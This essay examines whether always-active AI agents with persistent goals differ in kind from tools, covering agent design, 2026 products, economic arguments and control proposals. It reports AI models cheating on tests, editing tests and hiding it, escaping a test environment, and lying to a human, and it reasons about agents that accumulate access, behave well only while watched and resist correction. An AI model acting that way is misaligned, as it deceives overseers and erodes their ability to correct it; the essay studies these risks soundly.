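# Would an always-active AI with persistent goals be a new and dangerous kind of agent?

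## What "always active" and "persistent goals" mean

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that his field has for decades viewed every system as an agent, though some are very simple. The agents that companies began to sell around 2024 could do things like click buttons on web pages, file expense reports and write software, but they mostly worked on a task a person had assigned and then stopped. In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI released personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app and look for ways to help without being asked.

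These products give practical importance to a question AI safety researchers were asking before any of them existed, which is whether an AI that runs continuously and has lasting goals would be a new and dangerous kind of agent or the same tool left running for longer.

Some writers think such a system would matter far more than job automation because it would act on its own behalf. Others think AI remains a tool no matter how long it runs. A third group thinks the danger comes from how long the system runs and its access to accounts and machines, whatever its goals are.

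People on all sides of this argument often have different machines in mind, so it helps to begin with how the machines work.

### How a model that only answers becomes an agent that keeps working

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It runs only when a program calls it, and its weights (the numbers that make up the network) stay as training left them. This is hard to notice in a chatbot, because the whole conversation is sent back to the model with each new message so that the reply fits what came before.

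A programmer turns a model into an agent by putting it inside a loop. An ordinary program, often called a harness, sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces a request for one action, such as a search for trains from Vienna to Venice on 12 May. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the longer text. The model might then request the page for the cheapest ticket, and after that ask to fill in the passenger's name. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a request, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or money. Scientific American gives the example of a holiday planner that finds the best flight full and checks another airline. Here the harness has added "no seats left" to the record, and the model responds by requesting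 a search of another airline.

In this arrangement, the goal is a line of text near the top of the record. If somebody edits that line, the next call should produce a step towards the new goal.

A loop like this can run for hours or days, but a person still has to start it. A scheduler removes that need. It is a timer, like those that have started nightly backups for decades, and it can start the loop at seven each morning with a prepared instruction such as "check the fares". It can also start the loop in response to an event, such as an email arriving. ChatGPT could do both before OpenAI sold any always-active agent. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* describes an existing feature that runs one-off or recurring tasks and responds to events in Gmail, Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub. An always-active agent is one that keeps running, or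 starts itself on a schedule, without a person starting each piece of work, though it may be idle for much of the day.

The remaining part is memory. The record of a loop is normally lost when the loop ends. To carry anything forward, the harness lets the model write notes to a file, then puts all or the relevant ones into the text at the start of the next loop. The model's weights do not change. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore change the information the agent starts the next loop with.

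In *Chatbots to always-on AI*, the technology journalist Harsh Shivam writes that the new products come with their own cloud computers because an agent that works continuously needs a place to run software, store files and keep its state between sessions, whereas a chatbot needs little more than a model and a conversation.

An always-active agent can contain the same model as a chatbot that runs only when someone types. The loop, the timer and the notes are conventional software. Whether the model brings any goals of its own into the loop is a separate question that inspecting the timer would not answer.

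### Four properties that come apart

People who describe an AI that is "always on and wants things" usually mean that it runs continuously, starts work without being asked, remembers across sessions, and has a goal that outlasts the task. An assistant whose job is to keep a user's travel costs down can have any one of these four properties without the others.

Say the user wants a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. The assistant checks fares every few minutes for three weeks, buys a ticket and stops, and the harness deletes the record. This is continuous operation, but on one job that a person assigned, and the goal ended with the job. An agent that works for hours or days on one assigned task is a long-running agent. Most of the evidence about agents that work for a long time concerns agents of this kind.

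An AI can start work unasked even if it runs only briefly. Suppose an assistant is off, and its maker has set it to start whenever a trip appears in the user's calendar. It starts, finds a cheaper hotel than the one the user booked, suggests it, and shuts down without keeping any record. Nobody asked for the suggestion, but the maker wrote the trigger that prompted it, and the assistant carries nothing over to the next trip. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe a similar case, a robotic vacuum cleaner that starts itself from time to time to check how dusty the floor is. They are willing to call it an agent, though one that ranks low on the capacities they think make up agency, such as planning, learning and autonomy.

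With memory alone, the assistant runs only when its user asks for something. In March it books a train and notes that the user dislikes night buses and will walk half an hour to save a taxi fare. It doesn't run again until June, when the user asks about another trip and the harness adds the note to the model's input.

A goal that outlasts its task needs none of this machinery. The user can type "keep my travel costs down" into the settings, and the harness will add the line to every conversation. When the user later asks for a restaurant near a conference, the assistant picks one within walking distance. It runs only when called, starts nothing and writes no notes, but a goal set on one occasion affects what it does on another. Suppose the user then deletes the line and asks for a comfortable journey at any price, but the assistant still favours cheap seats because of something in its training.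 That goal also outlasts the task, and the user can't remove it by deleting a line of text.

A plain chatbot could have a goal of this kind, and most of the worry is about such goals. Running time, initiative and memory would give the goal many more chances to affect the world, which is a good reason to care about the combination. But evidence that an agent ran for a month doesn't show that it had such a goal, and a system that stops when its job is done may still have one.

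### Where a goal comes from, and what it is to want something

The line in the settings is a supplied goal, one that a person sets and can change by instruction. The leaning towards cheap seats is an acquired goal, one that a system develops through training, whether or not anyone intended it. Either kind can be a persistent goal, meaning one that keeps guiding a system's actions after the task or session in which it arose has ended.

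In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton write that the people who operate AI agents still set most of the agents' goals, much as a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and that the agents are free to choose only subgoals and plans. In their view, the concept of agency doesn't require this limit. Humans and other animals revise their goals as well as their plans, and an agent that couldn't do so would adapt less well when circumstances changed.

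Acquired goals are harder to picture. Training adjusts a model's weights so that outputs which score well become more likely. This strengthens whatever inside the model produces those outputs, and more than one thing might. If developers train a travel assistant on thousands of bookings and score it by the money it saves, they might get a model that does what its user asks, or one that steers towards low prices. If every user in the training data asked for low prices, both models would earn the same scores, and the developers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had. The models' behaviour would differ once a user said that price didn't matter.

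Some goals fit neither description neatly, because an agent forms them in the middle of a job. *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, describes an experiment by Nathan Cloos and his team at MIT. They placed thirteen copies of an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a simulated island, each alone and in the body of a crab. The agents had thirty hours, and their main assignment was to find out how the island worked. They threw and stacked blocks, some spelled out their own name with them, and one built a tower of blocks to climb the island's highest peak. The play also made the agents better at new tasks in the team's tests.

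An agent assigned to explore began climbing, though nobody had told it to. Cloos concludes that agents already on the market can set goals for themselves when people let them, and adds that the same agents can follow instructions exactly when told to. The climb is evidence of initiative, but it is weaker evidence of persistence, because it was a subgoal of the assignment to explore. It would count as a persistent goal only if the agent kept looking for things to climb when given an unrelated job a week later.

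In the behavioural sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it tends to reach checkmate whatever its opponent plays. This definition makes no claim about whether the system feels anything, and the argument about danger does not depend on that. Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree. A travel assistant that gives up when the first website fails to load wants the cheap fare only weakly. One that tries a second site, then looks for a nearby airport, then proposes moving the trip by a day wants it more strongly.

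By this measure, many agents already have goals that last as long as a job. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a new instruction can replace the goal. An assistant could pursue a cheap fare through every obstacle on Monday and, when told to, pursue the most comfortable seat just as persistently on Tuesday. An agent with a lasting goal would keep bringing about the same outcome under different instructions, including instructions against it. Researchers disagree about whether training a system to succeed at long tasks tends to produce lasting goals.

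### The always-active agents of late 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Google has Gemini Spark. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, had drawn a large following earlier in the year. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* lists other rivals, including SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot. It also cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

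All four run continuously, in that nobody has to keep a session open. Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it continues longer jobs after the user closes the app, and gets in touch if there is news or a step needs the user's consent. Each dot also has a cloud computer and a browser, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the product as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Spark runs in Google's cloud and, Shivam reports, can keep working across Gmail, Docs and Sheets while the user's device is locked or switched off. OpenClaw runs for as long as its host machine does. The help pages that Search Engine Journal reviewed suggest that dots combine scheduled checks with background reading, though the Indian Express writes that they never stop working.

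Dots start work unasked during that background reading, which OpenAI calls proactive research. A dot can read the connected sources that its user has permitted and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal reports that neither the user's rules nor the dot can lift these limits, and anything the dot then does with its findings must pass the usual safety checks. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI post published after the launch, gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

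Muse also makes unprompted suggestions, drawing on details the user may have mentioned only once. Meta has it check with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a separate program called the Sentinel, running on the same machine, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Spark looks more like an agent with standing orders, because the uses Shivam describes, such as moving information from Gmail into a spreadsheet and keeping calendars up to date, depend on ongoing instructions from the user. OpenClaw wakes at regular intervals and works through a checklist that its user can edit.

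These products all keep memory across sessions, but users have different degrees of control over it. Shivam lists Spark and the other two commercial agents among systems that retain context. People can tell Muse to forget things. OpenClaw keeps its notes in text files that the user can open and edit. A dot builds its memory from the apps the user connects, and disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal. They could only reset the dot, which deletes all its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks.

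The makers advertise goals that outlast a single task. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that take on "ongoing responsibility" and receive goals from users. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* invites users to hand over a goal that the dot can make progress on between conversations. Unlike a task, a responsibility has no set end. In one OpenAI example, a dot helps set up a small business and then keeps looking for leads as the business grows, a job that no single lead completes. Muse similarly takes a goal that a person has shared, helps draw up a plan and, in Meta's words, "advances the work on its own". Spark's ongoing instructions and OpenClaw's checklist are simpler versions of the same thing.

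These are all supplied goals. The user of a dot can pause it at any time, see what it is monitoring in the background and delete tasks. The agents also don't always complete their tasks. Dots stumbled a few times in OpenAI's live demonstration, and Meta has been testing a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse cannot complete.

OpenAI first released Dots to Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to some business users. Plus subscribers worldwide now have them, and OpenAI set 18 November 2026 as the date from which they are on by default in Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opts out. The catalogue has grown from over 4,000 plugins to over 10,000. Dots can now also complete purchases if the user approves each one, and OpenAI reports that they are less likely to ask again for permission the user has already given.

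No maker advertises an acquired goal, so a launch post is unlikely to reveal one. Users can control the harness, the scheduler and the notes. Resetting a dot clears all its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks, but doesn't change the underlying model, which was GPT-6 Astra at launch. If training had given that model a goal of its own, the goal would remain after the reset, and every other dot on the same model would have it too.

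## The case that it would be a new kind of agent, not automated labour

### How economists picture automation

Economists usually describe automation as machines taking over tasks that people used to do. For example, a firm with ten bookkeepers might buy software and lay off eight of them. The software is capital, meaning something people own and use to produce other things, and the bookkeepers supply labour. The owners decide what the software does, collect what it earns and spend the money, so people still make all the decisions and receive everything the firm earns.

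Korinek and Suh (2024) extend this picture to very capable AI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into small tasks of differing complexity and let machines master more and more complex ones. The end point may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task a person can. In their model, automation pushes wages down by taking tasks away from people, while the build-up of capital pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines master the most complex task that people can do.

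Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. In that economy, growth comes from adding computing power, and wages settle near the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. People may keep some work that growth does not depend on.

Neither model predicts good outcomes for workers, but both treat AI as something to own and expand, like equipment. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that economic models value output because people eventually consume it, and profit because it reaches human owners. If AIs owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would presumably count as consumption too, so the economy could grow quickly without people getting more of anything. The essay criticises economists for seldom stating whether the AIs in their models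 are agents, or whether they own capital, before working out the consequences.

### A species rather than a machine

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the standard picture fails completely for AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as found and run companies, do research and learn new skills, rather than just pass every test. Byrnes says this does not exist yet. He wrote in August 2025 that a language model asked to start a company and run it for years would "crash and burn".

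Such an AI has features of both capital and labour. It comes out of a factory and its owners can order more, but unlike a lathe, it can learn a new trade or notice that the town needs a bakery. Byrnes thinks the word "capital" brings in assumptions that hold for lathes but not for such AI, and that people with no economics training often reason better about it because they have seen films about robots and don't make those assumptions.

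Byrnes next argues that the market for AGI would have no equilibrium price. Economists teach that there is no fixed amount of work to share out, so a growing population does not run out of useful things to do. They also teach that many products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The first principle usually applies to workers and the second to products. Nobody can double the number of experienced engineers in a year, however useful they would be, whereas a factory can double its output of phones but will eventually run out of buyers. Both principles would apply to AGI, because each extra copy could find something worth doing and would cost less to make than the last. A profitable copy would then be a reason to make more.

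Byrnes offers humanity as a precedent, since it grew from a few thousand people to eight billion, with an economy of about $80 trillion. Human populations grow slowly, but cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and simple materials, can double in number in a day. Byrnes asks what would happen if automated factories could build more automated factories in a similar way.

"No equilibrium" is too strong if it means that buyers and sellers could never agree on a price. They could agree on one price today and another tomorrow, as they do in any growing economy, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth. Byrnes accepts that the loop would not continue forever, but he expects companies, or the AIs themselves, to overcome most shortages through redesign. The argument is more convincing as a claim about how fast the economy would grow than as a claim about equilibrium.

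A sceptic might also ask who would buy all this output if the workers had no wages. Byrnes answers that AIs could, even if they didn't want consumer goods such as films or cars. Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and that money pays rocket engineers just as spending on films would pay film-makers. An AI with an ambitious project would similarly buy chips, energy and materials. The project might be a cure for cancer if the AI's developers had succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, or something no person wanted if they had failed.

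Byrnes also points out that introductory economics shows how two parties can both gain by trading, but pays less attention to cases in which one party gains more by killing the other and taking its property. He describes AGI as "a new intelligent species on Earth" that would eventually be faster, smarter, better coordinated and more numerous than humans. People who met such a species would ask questions that nobody asks about an injection-moulding machine: what it wanted, who had the weapons, and whether its early friendliness would last once it was stronger.

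The comparison with a species assumes that AI will be able to found firms, copy itself and run long projects, and that it will do these things for its own ends. Byrnes defines AGI as having these abilities, but the definition leaves its motives open. A system could be able to found a company and still do so only when its owner asked. Byrnes is very pessimistic about the motives AGI would have, but the argument for that pessimism has to rest on how training works, not on economics.

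### Automating decisions

The economist Jakub Growiec, who agrees with much of this, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of a new species. In comments on LessWrong, he asks what people mean by automating "all tasks". Those tasks include management, political judgement, strategy, and making and carrying out plans, so in his view full automation already implies that AI has taken over.

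Growiec's example is a company that automates everything except the chief executive. The rest of the firm works at machine speed and then waits for one person to read a summary and decide. He thinks this could slow the company by orders of magnitude, and that a rival with an automated chief executive would drive it out of business. Boards of directors could therefore put an AI in charge just to keep their companies alive, even if none of them wanted one there.

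He uses the same reasoning to explain an oddity in surveys of AI researchers, who expect machines to be able to do every task long before all labour is automated. He thinks some delay makes sense, because AI may be expensive at first and laws may restrict it. But he suspects that respondents predict very long delays partly because they are reluctant to admit what full automation would involve.

The argument has a gap, however, because owning a company is not a task. Most shareholders already make almost no decisions about the companies they own, yet they collect dividends and can vote to replace the management. An automated chief executive could work for them under a supplied goal, such as "increase profits within the law", which they could change. Growiec answers that "all tasks" includes the work of government. As *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out, ownership is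 usually an entry in a database, and the entry is worth something because a state will enforce it. If AI systems ran the registry, the courts and the police, the shareholders' control would depend on those systems continuing to respect it. It therefore matters whether those systems have only the goals that people supply.

### "Aren't AIs just tools?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that AI systems already have goals that nobody supplied. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it part by part, as engineers would a screwdriver. Wanting a docile tool is therefore not enough to produce one, in their view.

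Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Programmers asked it to write code that would pass a set of tests. Instead of solving the problem, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the answers the tests checked for, or it changed the tests. Anthropic itself reported this. Some users added that the model hid the cheating in other files, which suggests that something in it registered that the user wanted a real solution. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the model cheated because training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected.

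They also mention that OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and that GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by saying it had a vision impairment. They write that a screwdriver that could plan its way out of the toolbox should no longer be called just a tool. They expect more of this behaviour as companies train models on longer and harder problems, which need more initiative. They note that companies are deliberately training them this way because customers want agents.

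These cases, all from 2023 to 2025, show less than the screwdriver comparison suggests. Like the agents that took up climbing on the simulated island, GPT-4 and o1 showed initiative within an assigned task, and there is no sign that either model had a goal that outlasted the task. The Claude case comes closer to supporting the argument. Claude cheated across many users and jobs, against the users' wishes, so the tendency came from its training rather than any one instruction, and it persists after a task ends. But it is a tendency to pass whatever test the model faces, which gives the model no reason to save resources for later.

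Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes much the same case in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He objects to people who describe AI as "just a tool that will be put to work in our economy". He calls current systems creatures, though he adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. His example is a program that he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in the middle of the course, hitting the same high-scoring target over and over, crashing into walls and catching fire, and it never finished the race.

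The boat shows how training can produce a goal the developers didn't intend. It also shows how narrow such a goal can be, since the program couldn't affect anything outside the game.

### What changes when the goal persists

These writers mostly don't distinguish a goal that ends with the job from one that outlasts it. Their comparison with jobs is much stronger once that distinction is clear. Suppose the travel assistant's trained preference for cheap fares is strong, and the assistant is very capable.

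An assistant whose only goal is to buy a cheap flight to Lisbon has nothing left to do once it has bought the ticket. An assistant with a lasting goal of keeping travel costs low can still look for savings on the hotel, next month's trip to Madrid, and perhaps the travel budget of everyone else in the office.

Because its job ends with the Lisbon trip, the first assistant has no further use for a leftover password or the user's growing trust, but both would make the second assistant's next saving easier. The second assistant would benefit from finishing each job with a little more access than it had at the start, and over a year those gains could add up to a lot.

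A lasting goal can also give the assistant a reason to wait. Suppose the user asks for a comfortable seat and checks the booking carefully. If the assistant's goal covers only this trip, it gets the cheap seat now or not at all, so it has no reason to wait. If the goal lasts, it could do better by booking the comfortable seat, staying in use, and going back to cheap ones when the user stops checking. Byrnes's worry about early friendliness is about this kind of patience. It is a serious problem for testing, because an obedient assistant and a patient one would both book the comfortable seat today.

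An agent with a supplied goal would treat a new instruction as simply the next thing to do, but an agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to avoid correction, because correction would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Staying in operation and holding resources would also serve the goal. It is a separate question whether real systems reason this way and, if they do, whether they act on it.

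An agent that isn't very capable could have a lasting goal and do none of this. Giving up a saving now for a larger one later takes planning and some understanding of what the user checks.

### An illustration of how gains accumulate

Some arithmetic shows how much accumulation can matter. The following figures are hypothetical and come from no study or forecast.

Suppose an agent sells a service online. In its first month it spends $1,000 on computing and takes in $1,100. It spends the whole $1,100 on computing the next month and takes in $1,210. If it keeps reinvesting everything at the same 10% monthly return, its monthly computing budget after n months is $1,000 × 1.1ⁿ. The budget doubles about every 7.3 months, reaching about $3,100 a month after one year and $30,900 after three.

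Suppose a firm replaces a bookkeeper with software that has the same costs and income. The owner takes the $100 profit each month and leaves the software as it is. After three years, the owner has collected $3,600, and the software is still doing one bookkeeper's work on $1,000 of computing a month.

The owner could also have reinvested the profit, as owners often do, so the growth doesn't require an AI with its own goal. It requires someone or something to keep choosing to reinvest. A person can stop when the business is big enough or starts to do harm, but an agent with a lasting goal that more resources would serve has no such stopping point.

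The example also generously assumes that the agent can keep its earnings, buy computing power and make contracts, either in its own name or through a person or company that lets it. If its legal owner can empty the account, the owner can end the growth at any time. A government could also freeze the account or tax the profits, and a computing provider could refuse to sell to it.

The assumption about demand matters at least as much. A 10% return at every size means that the thirtieth copy of the agent finds customers as easily as the first. If the market were so small that profit stayed at $100 a month no matter how much computing the agent bought, the budget would take ten months to double and would reach only $4,600 after three years. Competitors could reduce profit further, especially if they were running the same model. Byrnes expects unexploited opportunities to be practically unlimited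 for AGI as a whole, but this doesn't guarantee any single agent a steady return.

### What the job figures can test

Anyone who claims that a self-directed AI would matter far more than job losses from AI needs some idea of how large those losses are. So far they seem small overall, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to young workers' job troubles.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than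 if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

The economists call these patterns descriptive. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, or allow for remote work and rising interest rates. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds a similar pattern in government records. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped.

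In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined American survey data for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

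Both sets of results could be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and takes one in a hotel, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI without unemployment rising. The fall in hiring also has other possible explanations. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) calls the evidence contested and notes that in some settings the apparent effect of AI is much weaker once researchers account for working from home.

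The firms that spend most on AI may be hiring more. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. Firms that can afford a lot of AI may have been growing anyway, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

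On these figures, the harm from automation so far is limited and falls mainly on young workers in certain occupations. This makes it more plausible that something else about AI could matter more, but it isn't evidence that a self-directed AI would. When a company hires fewer trainees, managers have made that choice, and the owners keep any savings. The studies measure AI's effects within the standard economic picture, so they can't show what would happen outside it. Byrnes similarly warns that GDP could grow quite slowly through an enormous technological change if the new technology was cheap and regulation kept prices high in other sectors.

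### The economists' reply

Economists can accept Byrnes's logic and still reject his conclusion. They might agree that an AI able to found companies, copy itself cheaply and pursue its own projects would not behave like ordinary machinery. They leave these possibilities out of their models because they don't expect AI to have the necessary abilities or dispositions, at least within their forecast period. On this view, they disagree with Byrnes about AI, and what economics courses teach has little to do with it.

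Byrnes says he doesn't object to economists making that forecast openly, only to their leaving it unstated. His example is Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who has estimated AI's economic effects over ten years. Byrnes reads those estimates as assuming no new techniques that go far beyond today's language models, and he points out that those models didn't exist ten years earlier. He also thinks that many economists have never seriously considered the kind of AGI he describes, and that they take its strange consequences as proof that it can't happen.

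The reply's argument about abilities has become harder to defend since he wrote it, because companies now sell always-active agents. Its argument about dispositions has held up better, since the goals those companies advertise all come from users. An economist who expects AI to be capable but to have no lasting goals of its own could reasonably keep treating it as capital, though unusually productive.

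### Losing influence without an AI that wants it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even this economist should be worried. They suggest that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not run without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to what they want. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power.

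When railway workers strike today, trains stop, so the government and the company have to negotiate. If AI systems drove the trains, handled the repairs and sold the tickets, the same people could stop work and the trains would keep running. They could still vote. But if the state also got most of its revenue from AI companies, ministers would have good reason to listen to those companies first, and the companies could press for rules that sped up automation elsewhere. Each step might look sensible to the people who took it, and by the time most voters objected, they might have little bargaining power left.

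*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a similar loss of bargaining power. It argues that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's incentive to care about people and make those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace. Growiec notes that human rights, democracy and the welfare state all expanded while demand for skilled human labour was rising, and fears that they could shrink again if that demand disappeared.

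Two things can rise together without one causing the other. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies protect them well and politicians court their votes. But pensioners live among working people who expect to be old one day, and no country has tried to maintain democracy when hardly anyone's work was needed. The nearest comparison is states that live on oil revenue, which range from Norway to some very repressive governments. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the institutions a country already has.

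If Kulveit and colleagues are right, automation could be dangerous even without self-directed AI, because people could lose control of their institutions to systems that faithfully follow the goals they are given. Building only AI tools would not prevent this, since firms and governments would adopt the tools for the same competitive reasons. But the loss would probably be slow, and while it was happening people could still change the systems' instructions, tax their owners or keep certain decisions for themselves. The owners might resist these changes, but the systems would have no reason of their own to resist, whereas an AI with a lasting goal that conflicted with the changes could have such a reason.

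## The case that AI stays a tool however long it runs

A thermostat can run for thirty years and still do nothing but keep a room at the temperature set on its dial. People who think AI will remain a tool expect much the same of an always-active agent. In the strongest version of their view, future systems may be extremely capable and may work for months at a time, but neither ability nor running time gives them aims of their own, and people can keep deciding what the systems can access. Defenders of this view give quite different reasons for it, some of which have held up better than others.

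### Automation and autonomy

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, argues from how the technology works. By cognitive automation he means putting human skills and concepts into software, which then does tasks that people used to do. Programmers can write the rules by hand or train a model on examples. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that existed for its own sake, set its own goals and adapted to situations its makers never foresaw. He puts nearly all current AI in the first category and regards the second as science fiction. (He also describes cognitive assistance, which is the same technology as automation but built into products that help people think.)

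Chollet expects no path from one to the other because training fits a curve to a large set of examples, which lets the model produce outputs that fall between those examples. A travel assistant trained on thousands of bookings can handle a new one that resembles them. More examples will widen the range but, in his view, won't prepare it for something nobody thought to sample. He compares such a system to an animated cartoon, which can gain more scenes and realism but only performs what people planned. His evidence is driverless cars, which had taken about $100 billion and millions of lines of human-written code to handle a limited set of driving conditions.

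He wrote this before today's agents were on sale, and the part about adaptation now looks doubtful. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns what to do in unfamiliar puzzle environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra, the model behind Dots at launch, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), the score rose to 99.9% with a special harness that rival developers could not use. ARC Prize cautions that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended real world, but these scores still make it hard to maintain that current AI can't adapt to anything its makers didn't plan for.

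The result doesn't refute Chollet's other claim. He treats adaptability and self-chosen goals as parts of autonomy, presumably because animals have both. Astra learned the puzzles because somebody gave them to it, so a system may become very adaptable and still need someone to give it tasks. But a puzzle test can't confirm this, since a system with its own goals might solve the puzzles just as readily. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's point that a prompt can redirect a capable system supports the claim better than the cartoon does.

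### Control through deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and their argument doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can do. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small.

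Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system gets out of control only if it also gains power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They doubt that training can make a model reliably safe, but they expect people to be able to limit its power, because engineers and organisations have a lot of experience in limiting what a machine can do. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, tend to think that nobody could keep power from such a system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

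For example, a company could give its travel assistant a payment card with a £500 limit, let it see the calendar but not the email, and allow only bookings that staff can cancel within a day. A separate program could stop the assistant if it made three purchases in an hour. These limits would work as well after a year as on the first day, whatever goals the assistant had acquired in training. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar limits for AI systems in general, such as giving a system the least access its task requires and making its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every step, because the approver would soon click "yes" without reading, or a less careful competitor would win the business.

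They also expect institutions to slow adoption, which gives people time to find faults. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Failures also make buyers cautious. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its maker's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

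Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a dangerous system to fail long before anyone gives it much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They see the same process in driverless cars, where the cautious company Waymo got ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

An assistant that obeys only while the user is checking would pass every early trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect lying. They acknowledge that how much the internals reveal depends on the system's design and on investment in the research.

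Consumer use is another weak point in the argument about adoption. A hospital may spend years assessing a product, but somebody who installs Muse or a dot can connect an email account the same evening. Muse's quick uptake doesn't refute the argument, because downloads don't measure how much people use it and booking a restaurant is a much smaller job than running a hospital ward. But people can give these agents wide access to their affairs before seeing them work reliably on smaller jobs.

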